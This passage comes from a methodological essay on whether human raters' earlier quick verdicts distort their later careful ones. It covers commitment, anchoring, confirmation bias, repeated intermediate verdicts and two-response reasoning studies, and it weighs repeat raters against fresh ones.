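The 2011 paper also models when someone will keep a verdict they have come to doubt. Suppose a rater has accepted an answer and then finds evidence against it. Let *l* be the probability the rater now gives to the first verdict being right, and suppose it is below one half. If being right is worth 1, switching gains the rater (1 − *l*) − *l*, or 1 − 2*l*.

Switching also has a cost. Observers believe that a share α of raters are experts who always know the right verdict and therefore never switch. A rater who switches can't be one of them. A rater who keeps the verdict still has a probability α of being an expert in the observers' eyes. If looking like an expert is worth β, the rater keeps the first verdict whenever

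αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the left side is 0.2. A rater who is now 55% sure that the first verdict was wrong will keep it, because switching gains only 0.1. A rater who is 75% sure will switch, because that gains 0.5. Commitment therefore hides a change of mind only when the rater is not very sure of it. If this is right, raters will repeat their verdicts mainly on unclear items, where repetition is most harmful.

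The model also helps to explain why some verdicts should bind raters more than others. A signature raises β because it attaches the rater's name to any inconsistency. A supervisor who can reward or punish inconsistency also raises β. With an anonymous verdict, only the rater's self-image is at stake. Responsibility for a first decision can also affect how people read later information. In experiments on whether to keep investing in a failing project, Schultze (2012) found that people who had started the project evaluated information in a way that favoured reinvesting.

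Raters may also hold more firmly to a verdict they have explained, since changing it means withdrawing their reasons too. This is only a plausible guess, because none of these experiments compared explained verdicts with unexplained ones. The question matters because many teams ask raters for reasons as a check on quality.

Switching is less embarrassing when the circumstances have changed. Falk and Zimmermann point out that sticking to an old position can then look rigid or even stupid, which is why politicians try hard to explain what has changed. The team running an effort study can give raters a similar excuse by telling them that an hour with a search engine will often reveal things nobody could have seen in a minute. It should avoid telling them that their first verdicts were probably wrong, for reasons given below.

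Another of the 2011 experiments suggests that even a casual verdict given in a minute can influence a later one. Thirty-two students answered a survey that included a hypothetical question about how much of €15 they would give to charity, and their average answer was €4.27. Later in the session they received a real €15 to divide, and nobody reminded them of their answer. They gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 among 32 students whose survey had left out the question.

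The casual answer had moved the real donation about two thirds of the way from €7.63 to €4.27. About two thirds of the students also gave exactly the amount they had stated, roughly as the copying model predicts for a copying share of 0.67. The close match is partly luck, since some students would have given that amount anyway and the groups were small. But like a same-rater escalation, the experiment followed a casual answer with a serious one, and most of the effect of taking the question seriously disappeared.

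### Anchoring on one's own answer

Anchoring doesn't require an audience or a wish to be consistent. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, which Falk and Zimmermann describe, people saw a random number between 0 and 100, said whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was greater, and then estimated how many there were. The random number affected their estimates, although nobody could have felt committed to it. A rater's own first score is a more tempting starting point, because the rater had some reason for giving it.

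A rater may adjust a first score only until it seems acceptable, which can leave the final score too close to the first. Suppose that after an hour of checking, any score from 40 to 55 would seem fair. A rater who gave 70 after the first minute would stop at 55, while one who gave 30 would stop at 40. A rater with no earlier score might settle near 47. If the pass mark is 50, the first two raters keep their original verdicts and still disagree, even though they have checked the same evidence.

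This account predicts that anchoring will matter less when the extra work is decisive. If the hour narrowed the range to 46–49, the two raters would finish only 3 points apart, and both would fail the answer. On items that remain vague after an hour, the first score would still matter.

Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, describe two ways of making a second estimate that help show what anchoring would look like in the data. In their example, Sally estimates a percentage whose true value is 55. Her guesses vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and her first guess is 62. If she makes a second guess in the same way as the first, it will be below 62 about 76% of the time, so she will usually move in the right direction. But if she starts from 62 and has no idea whether it was too high or too low, she will move in the right direction only half the time.

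Raters who judge afresh should therefore move back toward the average after unusually high or low first scores, and anchored raters should move back less. A lasting personal slant also reduces this movement, so the team would need to estimate slant before attributing the reduction to anchoring. Raters who copy their first scores produce many exact repeats and the usual number of large changes, while anchored raters produce many small changes and few large ones. The donations look more like copying because they have exact repeats.

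### Giving later evidence less weight

A rater who tries hard to reconsider might still give new evidence too little weight. *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman, 2015) tested this by showing people eight numbers in quick succession. On some trials they then said whether the average was above or below 50, and on others they just pressed the space bar. They then saw eight more numbers and estimated the average of all sixteen. They didn't learn whether they had to make a choice until after the first eight numbers, so they couldn't have paid closer attention to those numbers on the trials with a choice.

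After making a choice, people gave less weight to the second eight numbers. Bronfman reports that choosing made the estimates worse and, in a visual experiment, made people less likely to revise a decision. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) re-analysed the number task and found the same reduced weighting after a choice in a task with moving dots. They also found that a choice increased the weight of earlier evidence about as much as it reduced the weight of later evidence. Overall, the estimates followed the true average about as well with a choice as without one.

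That last result is less reassuring for a rating study. The early and late evidence in these tasks were equally informative, so moving weight from one to the other did little harm. In a rating study, the evidence from an hour of checking is normally much better than the impression from the first minute, so giving it less weight would do more harm.

How much weight later evidence loses also depends on whether it agrees with the first choice. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) had ten people watch a cloud of moving dots and say whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a line. They then watched a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. The second cloud influenced their estimates more when it agreed with their choice than when it contradicted it. The same pattern appeared in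 data from 21 people in the number task.

Ten people is a small sample, though each did a great many trials. The researchers also tested several other explanations. One was that a passing bias affected both judgements and the choice itself did nothing, but this fitted worse for nine of the ten people. Another was that the first cloud, rather than the person's verdict on it, changed how they saw the second cloud, and this fitted worse too. A third was that the choice shifts the final estimate towards the chosen side, as an anchor would. There was some sign of such a shift, but it couldn't explain why people became less sensitive to differences among clouds that contradicted their choice. Both effects may occur together.

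An invented example shows how selective weighing could affect two raters who spend an hour on the same answer. After a minute, one leans towards rejecting it by 1 point and the other towards accepting it by 1 point. Both then find five pieces of evidence for the answer and three against. If each piece counts for 1 point, they finish at +1 and +3, so both accept. If they instead count evidence that supports their first leaning at 1.2 and contrary evidence at 0.8, the first rater finishes at −1 + 4 − 3.6 = −0.6 and still rejects, while the second finishes at 1 + 6 − 2.4 = +4.6. They began 2 points apart and end 5.2 points apart, despite finding identical evidence. Selective weighing can therefore drive raters further apart as they find more evidence, whereas under anchoring decisive evidence brings them together.

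Real raters choose what to look up, so they would not even find identical evidence. The title of *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* indicates that the bias also affects which evidence people look for. A rater who has rejected an answer may spend much of the hour looking for more errors.

Some recent evidence suggests that people could correct for the bias. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 30 people who watched a sequence of twelve discs and estimated the average position of their source. After six discs, people either chose left or right or received a cue that was correct 75% of the time. The discs that came just afterwards influenced the estimates more when they agreed with the choice or cue, and this difference was larger after people's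 own choices. The visual areas of the brain still registered the contrary discs precisely, so people had the information but made little use of it. Deliberate effort could therefore help them correct the bias.

All of these tasks last seconds, and the comparison between choices and cues in the study by Park and colleagues covers only the two discs that followed. These results don't show that the same discount operates in full for an hour, or on evidence that a rater writes down and compares. Asking raters to list the points against their first verdict may counter some of it, but these experiments didn't test that.

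### Many effort steps

If a team records a rater's verdict after a minute, five minutes, twenty minutes and an hour to see how it settles, each recorded verdict may make the next one harder to change. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, told people about a murder suspect called Smith, whom 95% at first thought innocent, and then presented twelve weak pieces of evidence against him. Some people gave a new verdict only at the end, and others after every six, four, three or two pieces, or after each one. The analysis covers 425 people.

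The more often people gave a verdict, the more likely they were to call Smith innocent every time, except for a dip at the highest number of verdicts. This is surprising because each extra verdict is another chance to say "guilty", if only by mistake. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, repeated the experiment with 581 new recruits and reached the same conclusions.

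They explain the result with a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory, without any claim about physics in the brain. In the model, giving a verdict resets a person's opinion so that it fully matches the verdict. After a reset, the chance of changing grows at first with the square of the evidence. A quarter of the evidence therefore produces only about a sixteenth of the chance, and four quarters with a verdict after each produce about a quarter of it in total. In the idealised version, with *N* verdicts and evidence of total strength γ, the probability that the original verdict survives is

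[cos²(γ / *N*)]^*N*

Suppose an hour of uninterrupted work would overturn 30% of first verdicts. By this formula, the same hour would overturn 16% if raters recorded two verdicts during it, including the final one, 8% if they recorded four, and 3% if they recorded twelve. With four, only about 2% of verdicts would flip at each step. The team would conclude that verdicts had settled after the first minute, when its own repeated requests for a verdict had kept them from changing. A steady copying share lowers the flip rate by a fixed proportion, but here the team could make the flip rate as low as it liked by adding steps.

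The formula's predictions are too extreme because people sometimes give an answer that doesn't match their opinion. Yearsley and Pothos estimate that this happens about 3% of the time, and it accounts for the dip when people give many verdicts. Their model fitted the data far better than a rival in which an earlier verdict has no effect on a person's opinion. That comparison doesn't test ordinary commitment, which might explain the data just as well. People had to justify every verdict and then saw a screen reminding them of it, and both should make a verdict harder to abandon. Yearsley and Pothos consider treating the memory of an earlier verdict as extra evidence, but set the idea aside as ad hoc.

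Whichever explanation is right, two studies with the same total effort may report different stability because one asked for verdicts more often. A team can check for this by giving every rater one hour, randomly varying how many verdicts they record during it, and comparing only their final verdicts with their first. If the raters who recorded more verdicts end up closer to their first, recording verdicts is part of the cause of the stability.

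### When being asked again makes people switch

Every mechanism so far makes verdicts look too stable, but repeating a question can also make them look unstable. People don't usually repeat a question when they are happy with the first answer, so a rater may take the second request as a hint that something was wrong.

Some studies require people to change their answers, so they can't measure how often raters would change their minds if left alone. Gaertig and Simmons studied when the average of two guesses by one person is more accurate than the first guess alone. After people had estimated, for example, what share of survey respondents preferred politics to sports, the researchers showed them their estimate and told them to give a different one. Exact agreement between the two guesses in such a study is therefore zero, whatever people believe.

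The wording of the second request can also affect the direction of the change. Across nine studies with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons asked some people whether their first guess had been too high or too low before they guessed again. Those people were more likely to make a more extreme second guess in the same direction as the first. For most questions, this made the average of the two guesses less useful. A team that asks "Were you too strict or too lenient?" may therefore get changes that have little to do with the extra hour.

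Yielding once may also make it easier to yield again. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who began with the harder series, judging the lines from memory, made 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that students who had yielded when unsure were then more likely to yield when they could see the answer.

The copying model can include switching. Let *s* be the share of accept-or-reject verdicts that raters reverse only because someone asked again, and *c* the share they copy. The rest match the first verdict with probability *a*, as before. Then:

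observed agreement = *c* + (1 − *c* − *s*)*a*

With *a* = 0.70, *c* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.10, the observed agreement is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.69. This is close to the correct figure of 0.70, although the earlier judgement has influenced 30% of the verdicts. The net shift is still wrong. If uninfluenced work would lower acceptance from 60% to 45%, copied verdicts still have a 60% acceptance rate and reversed verdicts have a 40% rate, so the team sees 0.20 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.70 × 45% = 47.5%. Acceptance falls by 12.5 points instead of 15.

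Carryover makes ratings look less stable than they are whenever *s* is greater than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. On unclear items, where *a* is 0.50, this happens only if reversals outnumber copies, but on clear items, where *a* is 0.90, one reversal is enough to cancel out nine copies. A few raters who second-guess themselves can therefore make clear items look less stable than they are.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

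The table lists the expected signs of each mechanism and the precautions that should weaken it. "Hiding" means not showing raters their first verdict, and "private" means nobody else can connect the verdict with the rater. The entries for waiting are predictions, because all of these experiments collected the later judgement within the same session.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Does hiding help? | Does privacy help? | Does waiting help? |
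|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment in front of others | Stability rises when raters sign their verdicts or expect someone to compare them | A little, if raters forget | Yes, if raters believe in it | Yes, as raters forget |
| Commitment to oneself | Stability is higher after a written verdict than after silent reading, even with no audience | Yes, if raters forget | Little | Yes, as raters forget |
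| Anchoring on the first score | Many small changes, few large ones, and little drift back from extreme scores | Yes, if raters forget | No | Yes, as raters forget |
| Less weight for all later evidence | Final verdicts follow the first minute's evidence too closely | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably, but untested |
| More weight for agreeing evidence | Raters who began on opposite sides stay apart or move further apart on the same evidence | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably, but untested |
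| Taking the second request as a hint | Reversals on clear items, at a rate that depends on the wording of the request | A little, since a reminder strengthens the hint | Little | Yes, if raters no longer recognise the item |

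## Do raters who have judged before end up with different verdicts from fresh raters?

A rater's two verdicts on an item don't reveal what the second would have been without the first. Fresh raters can supply the missing figure. A team can compare their hour-long verdicts with those of people who judged the same answers earlier. If raters copy, the repeat group's average should fall between its own first verdicts and the fresh group's. In the running example, acceptance fell from 60% to 51% among repeat raters, and would have fallen to 45% without copying. They stopped 6 points short of a 15-point fall, which gives back the copying share of 40%. In general:

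*c* = (fresh − second) / (fresh − first)

Each term is an average, so the formula works for scores as well as acceptance rates. It misses carryover that cancels out, such as copying on some items and needless reversals on others. If the extra effort barely changes verdicts, the denominator is small and the estimate becomes very unreliable. Most of the available studies have this problem.

### A paper with a frozen graph

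At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply, and may then revise their scores, but few do. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the 2016 NeurIPS conference, where only 9.8% of reviews changed in score after the reply. Anchoring might explain this, but so might weak replies, and nobody knows what scores a given reply ought to produce. The researchers therefore constructed a case in which they knew how the scores should change.

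They randomly split 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, into two groups of 54. During a half-hour video call, everyone reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result was an animated graph. In the control group the animation ran properly and showed the proposed method raising a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. In the other group it stuck on the first frame, where the score had reached only 2.23.

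The researchers told everyone that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on any animated figures. People who had seen the frozen graph wrote "N/A". The experimenter then acted surprised, asked them to refresh the page, and invited them to revise their review now that the graph worked.

If authors correct a mistake in their paper, reviewers may mark them down for carelessness, which would look just like anchoring. The experiment therefore used a technical fault, a graph that failed to load, because nobody could blame the authors for it. The fault also meant that every reviewer received the same correction, whatever they had criticised, and that both groups ended up having seen the same paper.

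| | First scores, frozen graph | Revised scores | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation: how well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised overall scores moved three quarters of the way from the original scores to the control group's, which gives a copying share of about 25%. The revised Evaluation scores moved slightly past the control group's, so their copying share was about zero.

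Liu and colleagues measured the differences with a statistic called *A*. It is the probability that the control score is higher when one person is drawn at random from each group of 54, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. For the overall scores, *A* was 0.59 at first and 0.50 after the revision. For Evaluation, it fell from 0.64 to 0.49.

The researchers tested the null hypothesis that revised and control scores come from the same distribution. They shuffled the scores between the two groups 100,000 times and counted how often the control group's lead was at least as large as the one observed. After correcting for testing two measures, they got a p-value of 0.61 for each, so they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

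That doesn't show that anchoring was absent. The 95% confidence interval for *A* on the revised overall scores runs from 0.40 to 0.61. The original gap (*A* = 0.59) lies inside it, so the comparison can't exclude a remaining gap as large as the one the frozen graph created. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points within each group. With groups of 54, the margin of error on a difference in averages is then about 0.6 points either way, more than the whole gap of 0.52. So although we know how far these reviewers moved, the comparison gives only a rough estimate of how far they should have moved.

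The Evaluation scores are more informative because the frozen graph affected them more. Their interval runs from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the original 0.64, so reviewers did not simply keep their original scores. But the upper end of the interval corresponds to about two thirds of the original gap, so a copying share of one half would still fit the data. The researchers had planned to analyse only the average overall score. They added Evaluation later, and switched to *A* because the steps on the scale may not be equal. Both changes are sensible, but the most reassuring result comes from an analysis they didn't preregister.

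Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, a within-rater stability of 72%, but that alone doesn't show stubbornness. The group needed to add only 28 points in total to match the control average, and those 15 reviewers added 21, so most reviewers could keep their score without the group falling far short. Some seemed to accept the new evidence without changing their score, since 31 rewrote their comment on Evaluation and 22 changed the score. A better result might improve a reviewer's opinion by less than a full point on a four-point scale.

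There is one hint of anchoring, among the less confident reviewers. The 13 in the revised group averaged 5.62, while the 13 in the control group averaged 6.15. Among the 41 reviewers in each group who felt at least fairly confident, both averages were exactly 6.00. This fits the prediction that people mostly keep a doubtful verdict when they aren't sure it is wrong, but with 13 people per group the difference could easily be chance.

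The situation also made revision unusually easy. The reviewers received a new fact and could blame their earlier score on a broken web page. A rater who spends an hour checking an answer has no such excuse, and often has to conclude that they missed something that was there all along. The researchers also point out that no other reviewers or senior colleagues could see a reviewer change a score, so reviewers had no reason to worry about how it would look. I would therefore treat this result as close to a best case for repeat raters.

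### Answering the same puzzle twice

Psychologists who study reasoning have for years had the same person answer a question twice, seconds apart, with more effort the second time. In the *two-response method*, people first answer as fast as they can, often while holding a pattern in memory to keep their minds busy. They then see the question again and take as long as they like. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used this method to test the popular theory that quick intuition produces wrong answers and slow thought corrects them. They found that the first answer was often already right.

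Carryover could distort this finding. If people stick to a wrong first answer to look consistent, slow thought will seem to correct fewer errors than it can. This may have happened in earlier experiments by Thompson and others, where people hardly ever changed their first answer. Bago and De Neys raise another possible explanation, that people ignored the instruction to be quick and did their thinking before the first answer. If raters likewise overrun their minute, the later hour is likely to change fewer verdicts.

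Comparing separate groups would avoid the problem of raters sticking to their first answer. In one older experiment, people with only two seconds to judge an argument made more errors than people with unlimited time. But as Bago and De Neys point out, this doesn't show that anyone in the unhurried group began with the wrong answer and corrected it. Researchers who want to follow individual changes of mind have to ask the same person twice. As a check, they use a second group who answer only once, without time pressure. If people stick to their first answers to stay consistent, the final answers of those asked twice should be worse than the second group's.

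*Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports that Thompson's group and Bago and De Neys had both argued against such an effect, and tests for it with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. On these mismatched words, 25 people who answered once were right 93.2% of the time. The 44 people who answered twice were right 67.3% of the time on their first answer and 92.5% on their second, which gives a copying share of about 3%.

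The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a share of nearly 40% would also fit the data. The comparison may also make the people who answered twice look better than they were. The researchers dropped six of them for poor first answers, and dropped about 42% of all trials because people had missed the deadline or failed the memory task. The remaining trials probably came from people's more attentive moments, while the people who answered once went through no such filter.

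Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, applied the method to 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a trick. One trick question asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, and people tend to answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Fifty people who answered once, without hurry, were right 63.9% of the time, while the final answers of 100 people who answered twice were right 64.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that this is direct evidence against a consistency effect.

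The match is even closer than it looks. More of the trick questions dropped out because people missed the deadline or failed the memory task, which left the repeat group with slightly easier questions. With equal numbers of trick and sound questions, its accuracy would be about 64.0%. But the test is weak, because time to think raised accuracy by only about 9 points over all the questions and the margin of error on the comparison is about 6 points. Even a copying share of 60% would have been hard to detect. A comparison on the trick questions alone would have been a better test, since accuracy rose from 20% to 36% on those and only from 89% to 92% on the sound questions.

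In another experiment by Beucler and colleagues, 200 people each answered one set of questions in a hurry and a different set at leisure, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Over all the questions, the share of answers that named the tempting option ("two" for the Ark) was 4.2 points lower in the unhurried set. In two experiments where people answered the same questions twice, the share fell by 4.6 and 4.3 points. The drops are similar, though the comparison is rough and half of the 200 people had easier trick questions.

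### When repeat raters do less of the work

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) provides the clearest sign of carryover. The study divided 3,667 British residents into 18 groups of about 200 and gave each person five trick questions. One question asked the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 pence, but the correct answer is 5. The options also included 1 and 9 pence, which are neither correct nor tempting, so choosing one of them is a plain slip.

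Two of the groups answered twice and had to give their first answer within five seconds. They then saw the question again with their first answer on the screen, were asked to revise or confirm it, and had to wait at least ten seconds. One of these groups also had to explain its reasoning in writing. Other groups answered only once, with either the ten-second wait or the written explanation.

Isler and Yilmaz compare each group with people who had no special instructions. They don't compare the repeat groups with their fresh counterparts, but the distributions they publish make that comparison possible. The averages and copying shares in the table come from those distributions.

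| Measure and task | First answer | Second answer | Fresh people | Implied copying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 5, with a wait | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 17% |
| Right answers out of 5, with an explanation | 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.55 | 38% |
| Slips out of 3, with a wait | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Slips out of 3, with an explanation | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 55% |

When people only had to wait, the differences between the repeat and fresh groups were well within chance. When they had to write an explanation, the repeat group got 0.33 fewer questions right than the fresh group, or about two standard errors. The copying share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 75%. People who explained an answer from scratch made few slips, while those who had already answered in haste kept many of theirs. That difference is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute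 to chance, even though the researchers didn't plan the comparison.

This is probably because repeat people could write a few words defending the answer on the screen, while fresh people had to work out an answer in order to explain it. Fresh people who had to explain their answers typically took 389 seconds over the five questions, and repeat people took 205 seconds over the same task. The repeat people had spent only 38 seconds on their first answers, so having read the questions before can't account for the 184 seconds they saved.

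This form of carryover affects the rater's effort as well as the verdict. A rater with an hour to check an answer may decide after twenty minutes that the first verdict was fine. The team would then record the verdict as the result of an hour's work when it took only twenty minutes. Logging the time that repeat and fresh raters spend would be an easy way to detect this, but it would miss a rater who spends the full hour looking for reasons to keep the first verdict.

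### Does expecting a second look change the first?

Judging twice can also distort the first verdict, because raters who know they will get another chance may take less care the first time. Their first verdicts would then be worse than those of raters who expected to judge only once, and the extra effort would seem to achieve more than it does. Suppose raters who expect only one quick look accept 60% of the answers, while raters who know they will later get an hour skim and accept 64%. If both groups would accept 45% after an hour of work unaffected by their first verdicts, acceptance would fall by 15 points in the first group and 19 in the second.

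In many studies, researchers tell people in advance that they will answer each question a second time. Beucler and colleagues told people this, and added that they didn't need to think about their first answer. In *Reasoning about climate change*, people who rated their agreement with arguments on a scale from 0 to 100 received much the same instructions.

In *Does allowing for changes of mind influence initial responses?*, Taylor, Nguyen and Evans (2024) tested whether people are less cautious in their first response when they know they can change it. In three experiments on rapid decisions, they told only some people that they could change their response. They fitted a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. People who are less cautious because they can correct themselves should have a lower threshold. Being able to change a response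 made no difference to first responses in any of the experiments, and the analyses gave at least moderate support for there being no effect.

Isler and Yilmaz's results are consistent with this. The two groups that answered twice averaged 1.65 and 1.69 correct answers on their first attempt, compared with 1.53 in a group that answered only once under the same five-second limit. If the repeat groups were expecting a second chance, it didn't make them careless. Their small advantage could be due to chance, and most answers in all three groups came after the time limit anyway.

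These results may not carry over to paid rating. A decision that takes a second or two leaves little effort to save. Raters have much more reason to skim when they must read hundreds of answers for a minute each and know they will later spend an hour on every one. A team can test whether this changes first verdicts by telling a random half of its raters about the second round before the first round starts, then comparing the two halves.

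If raters know that a second round is coming, they can treat their first verdict as provisional, which should make it easier to abandon. The two-response studies may therefore understate the carryover in a study whose raters believed that their first verdict was final. Keeping the second round secret has a drawback too, because a surprise request may suggest to raters that they got something wrong.

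### What might explain the differences

In all of these studies, the second verdicts moved towards those of fresh raters, usually most of the way. The smallest shift, for slips among people who had to explain their answers, was 45% of the distance. Repeat raters would therefore have shown the right direction of change every time, but the studies differ in how much of the change they would have missed.

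One likely reason is that a second look settled the answer in some tasks but not in others. Once the graph worked, people could see which result was stronger, and someone with time to look at a coloured word can see its colour. The bat-and-ball problem offers nothing new on a second reading, and the tempting answer still feels right. Anchoring predicts this pattern. The Moses questions fit it less well, because they also offered no new information, yet people who answered twice did as well as those who answered once. However, that comparison could have missed a large effect.

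The amount of work in the second round may matter too. A ten-second wait did little for fresh raters, who scored about the same as people given no instructions, so repeat raters had little benefit to miss. Writing an explanation helped fresh raters more, and repeat raters who wrote one scored lower than they did. Seeing their first answers probably contributed to this gap but can't fully explain it, because the repeat raters who only had to wait saw theirs too.

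In these experiments, people gave their second verdict within minutes of the first, when they could still remember it, which should increase carryover. But they often gave the first verdict within seconds, under instructions not to think, so they had little commitment to it, which should reduce carryover.

Checking a written answer for an hour most resembles the explanation task. The rater gets no new facts without looking for them, the work is demanding, and the rater can cut it short by relying on an earlier verdict. The fact that reviewers revised their scores when a graph started working therefore doesn't show that carryover will be negligible in such a study. The 40% copying share in the running example is invented. It is close to the 38% for right answers in the explanation task, but the true share for an hour of checking could be well above or below 40%.

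## Should the same raters judge at every effort level, or fresh raters at each?

Nobody knows how much a rater's earlier verdict will distort the one they give after an hour of checking, so a team has to choose its raters based on what it wants to find out. If it wants to know where people end up when they judge an answer quickly and then think about it for longer, the direct method is to use the same raters at every effort level. If it wants to know what verdicts an hour of careful work produces, it needs raters who have never judged the answers.

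In the running example, repeat raters accept 51% of the answers after an hour and fresh raters accept 45%. The 51% figure correctly describes people who gave a verdict after a minute and then spent an hour checking it. It is wrong only if the team presents it as the acceptance rate that an hour of checking produces on its own.

### Persistence as part of deliberation

Someone might object that carryover isn't a bias. A referee forms an impression of a paper from its abstract, and that impression affects the next three hours of reading. If first impressions persist whenever people think carefully, a study that removed them would describe a kind of deliberation nobody engages in.

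A principle from Greenwald's *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976) supports this objection. A study's results apply elsewhere to the extent that its conditions resemble the conditions there. People often meet persuasive messages in clusters, for example on a newspaper's opinion page, so a researcher studying trust in different sources may do better to show each person several messages. But patients don't normally receive several rival therapies for a phobia, so a researcher comparing therapies should give each patient only one.

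By that standard, repeat raters are right for some purposes. Conference organizers who ask reviewers to reconsider their scores want to know what those same reviewers will do, including how commitment to their first scores affects them. A company should expect acceptance to fall to 51% if it plans to send its ratings back to the people who gave them, and to 45% if it plans to buy one-hour ratings from new people.

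The objection fails when the team asks whether verdicts converge, because repeating an earlier verdict is by definition not convergence. Even if people naturally stick to their hasty verdicts, their consistency is no evidence that those verdicts would hold up if someone else examined the items for an hour.

Fresh raters form first impressions too. Someone who spends an hour on an answer may be leaning towards rejecting it after the first minute, and any influence of that leaning is already included in the 45%. Repeat raters also record an early verdict and return to the answer later, and the experiment with the bowl of peas suggests that recording a judgement has an effect of its own. The 6-point gap between the groups therefore measures the effect the study added by asking for an early verdict, not the effect of first impressions in general. Fresh raters can't show what people would conclude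 without a first impression.

### What fresh raters can't reveal

With fresh raters, the team gets two acceptance rates, 60% and 45%, from different people. Separate groups show how outcomes are distributed under each condition, but not how one person's outcomes under the two conditions are related (List, 2025, *The Experimentalist Looks Within*). The team therefore can't tell how many individual verdicts an hour would change.

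It can work out limits, though. Let *x* be the share of verdicts that would go from accept to reject, and *y* the share that would go from reject to accept. Acceptance falls by 15 points, so *x* − *y* = 0.15, and the flip rate is *x* + *y* = 0.15 + 2*y*. Since *y* can't be negative, the flip rate is at least 15%. And since only 40% of verdicts start as rejections, *y* can't exceed 0.40, so the flip rate is at most 0.15 + 2 × 0.40 = 95%. In general, for acceptance rates *p* and *q*:

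|*p* − *q*| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

All four columns below fit the same two acceptance rates.

| | Fewest flips | Running example | Unrelated verdicts | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept to reject | 15% | 22.5% | 33% | 55% |
| Reject to accept | 0% | 7.5% | 18% | 40% |
| Flip rate | 15% | 30% | 51% | 95% |

With the fewest possible flips, the only verdicts that change after an hour are those on bad answers that raters accepted in the first minute. A flip rate of 95% is absurd, but the team would get 51% if quick verdicts were unrelated to careful ones, and anyone who relies on quick ratings would want to rule that out.

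The team can narrow the range by having several fresh raters judge each answer at each effort level. Suppose raters accept half of the answers 80% of the time at both levels, and the other half 40% of the time after a minute and 10% after an hour. The overall acceptance rates are still 60% and 45%. But the flip rate must be between 0% and 40% for the first half and between 30% and 50% for the second, so the overall flip rate is between 15% and 45%. The range gets narrower as raters agree more about each answer.

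Separate groups also can't show how much individual changes in score vary. The variance of those changes is the sum of the variances at the two levels, minus twice the covariance between a person's two scores, and separate groups have only one score per person. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 at each level, the changes could have a standard deviation of 0, with everyone moving by the same amount, or 20, with the highest and lowest scorers trading places.

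Observing the same people more than once can show how many of them respond to a treatment, as well as the average effect. List sent men and women to bargain with the same sports-card dealers, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Six of the dealers quoted men $110 on average and women $120. Three quoted the woman more, one quoted her less, and two quoted both the same. If each dealer had met only the first buyer, the measured gap would have been $1.67, and nobody could have counted how many dealers discriminated.

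This worked because the dealers saw hundreds of customers a day, so one buyer had no effect on the price they quoted the next. List calls this condition *causal transience*, meaning that what happens in one round must not affect the others. The design also requires everyone to stay for every round, and nothing else that matters to change in between. Raters who recognise an answer they have already judged violate causal transience. Using the same raters lets the team count how often a rater's verdict changes, but raters who copy their earlier verdicts make that count too low.

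Tucker-Drob (2011) observes that researchers have mostly used randomised experiments to estimate average effects, and offers a framework for studying how effects differ between people. Unlike a flip rate, which depends on individual changes, a net shift is an average effect, so a team that needs only the net shift can use fresh raters at each effort level.

### Do separate groups mean the same thing by a 7?

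Fresh raters at different effort levels may not use the scale in the same way. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked some people to rate how large the number 9 is, from 1 for very small to 10 for very large, and asked others to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

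*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale itself had produced this result. On Birnbaum's scale, 9 again got a higher average rating (6.10) than 221 (4.51), but more than half of the people asked about 9 had entered a 9. On a slider without numbers, the order reversed, and 9 averaged 2.61 while 221 averaged 3.79. The general warning still held, however. On the slider, people rated 9 higher than 009 and −2 higher than 2, presumably because the zeros bring three-digit numbers to mind and the minus sign brings negative ones.

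In an effort study, both groups judge the same answers, but the effort level may change the standard they use. Someone with an hour and an instruction to check every claim may take 70 out of 100 to mean "correct in every detail", while someone with a minute takes it to mean "looks fine". Average scores would then be lower with more time even if nobody found an error. Random assignment can't prevent this, because it makes the groups alike only until they learn how long they have. Accept-or-reject verdicts have the same problem, since raters given an hour may set a higher standard for acceptance.

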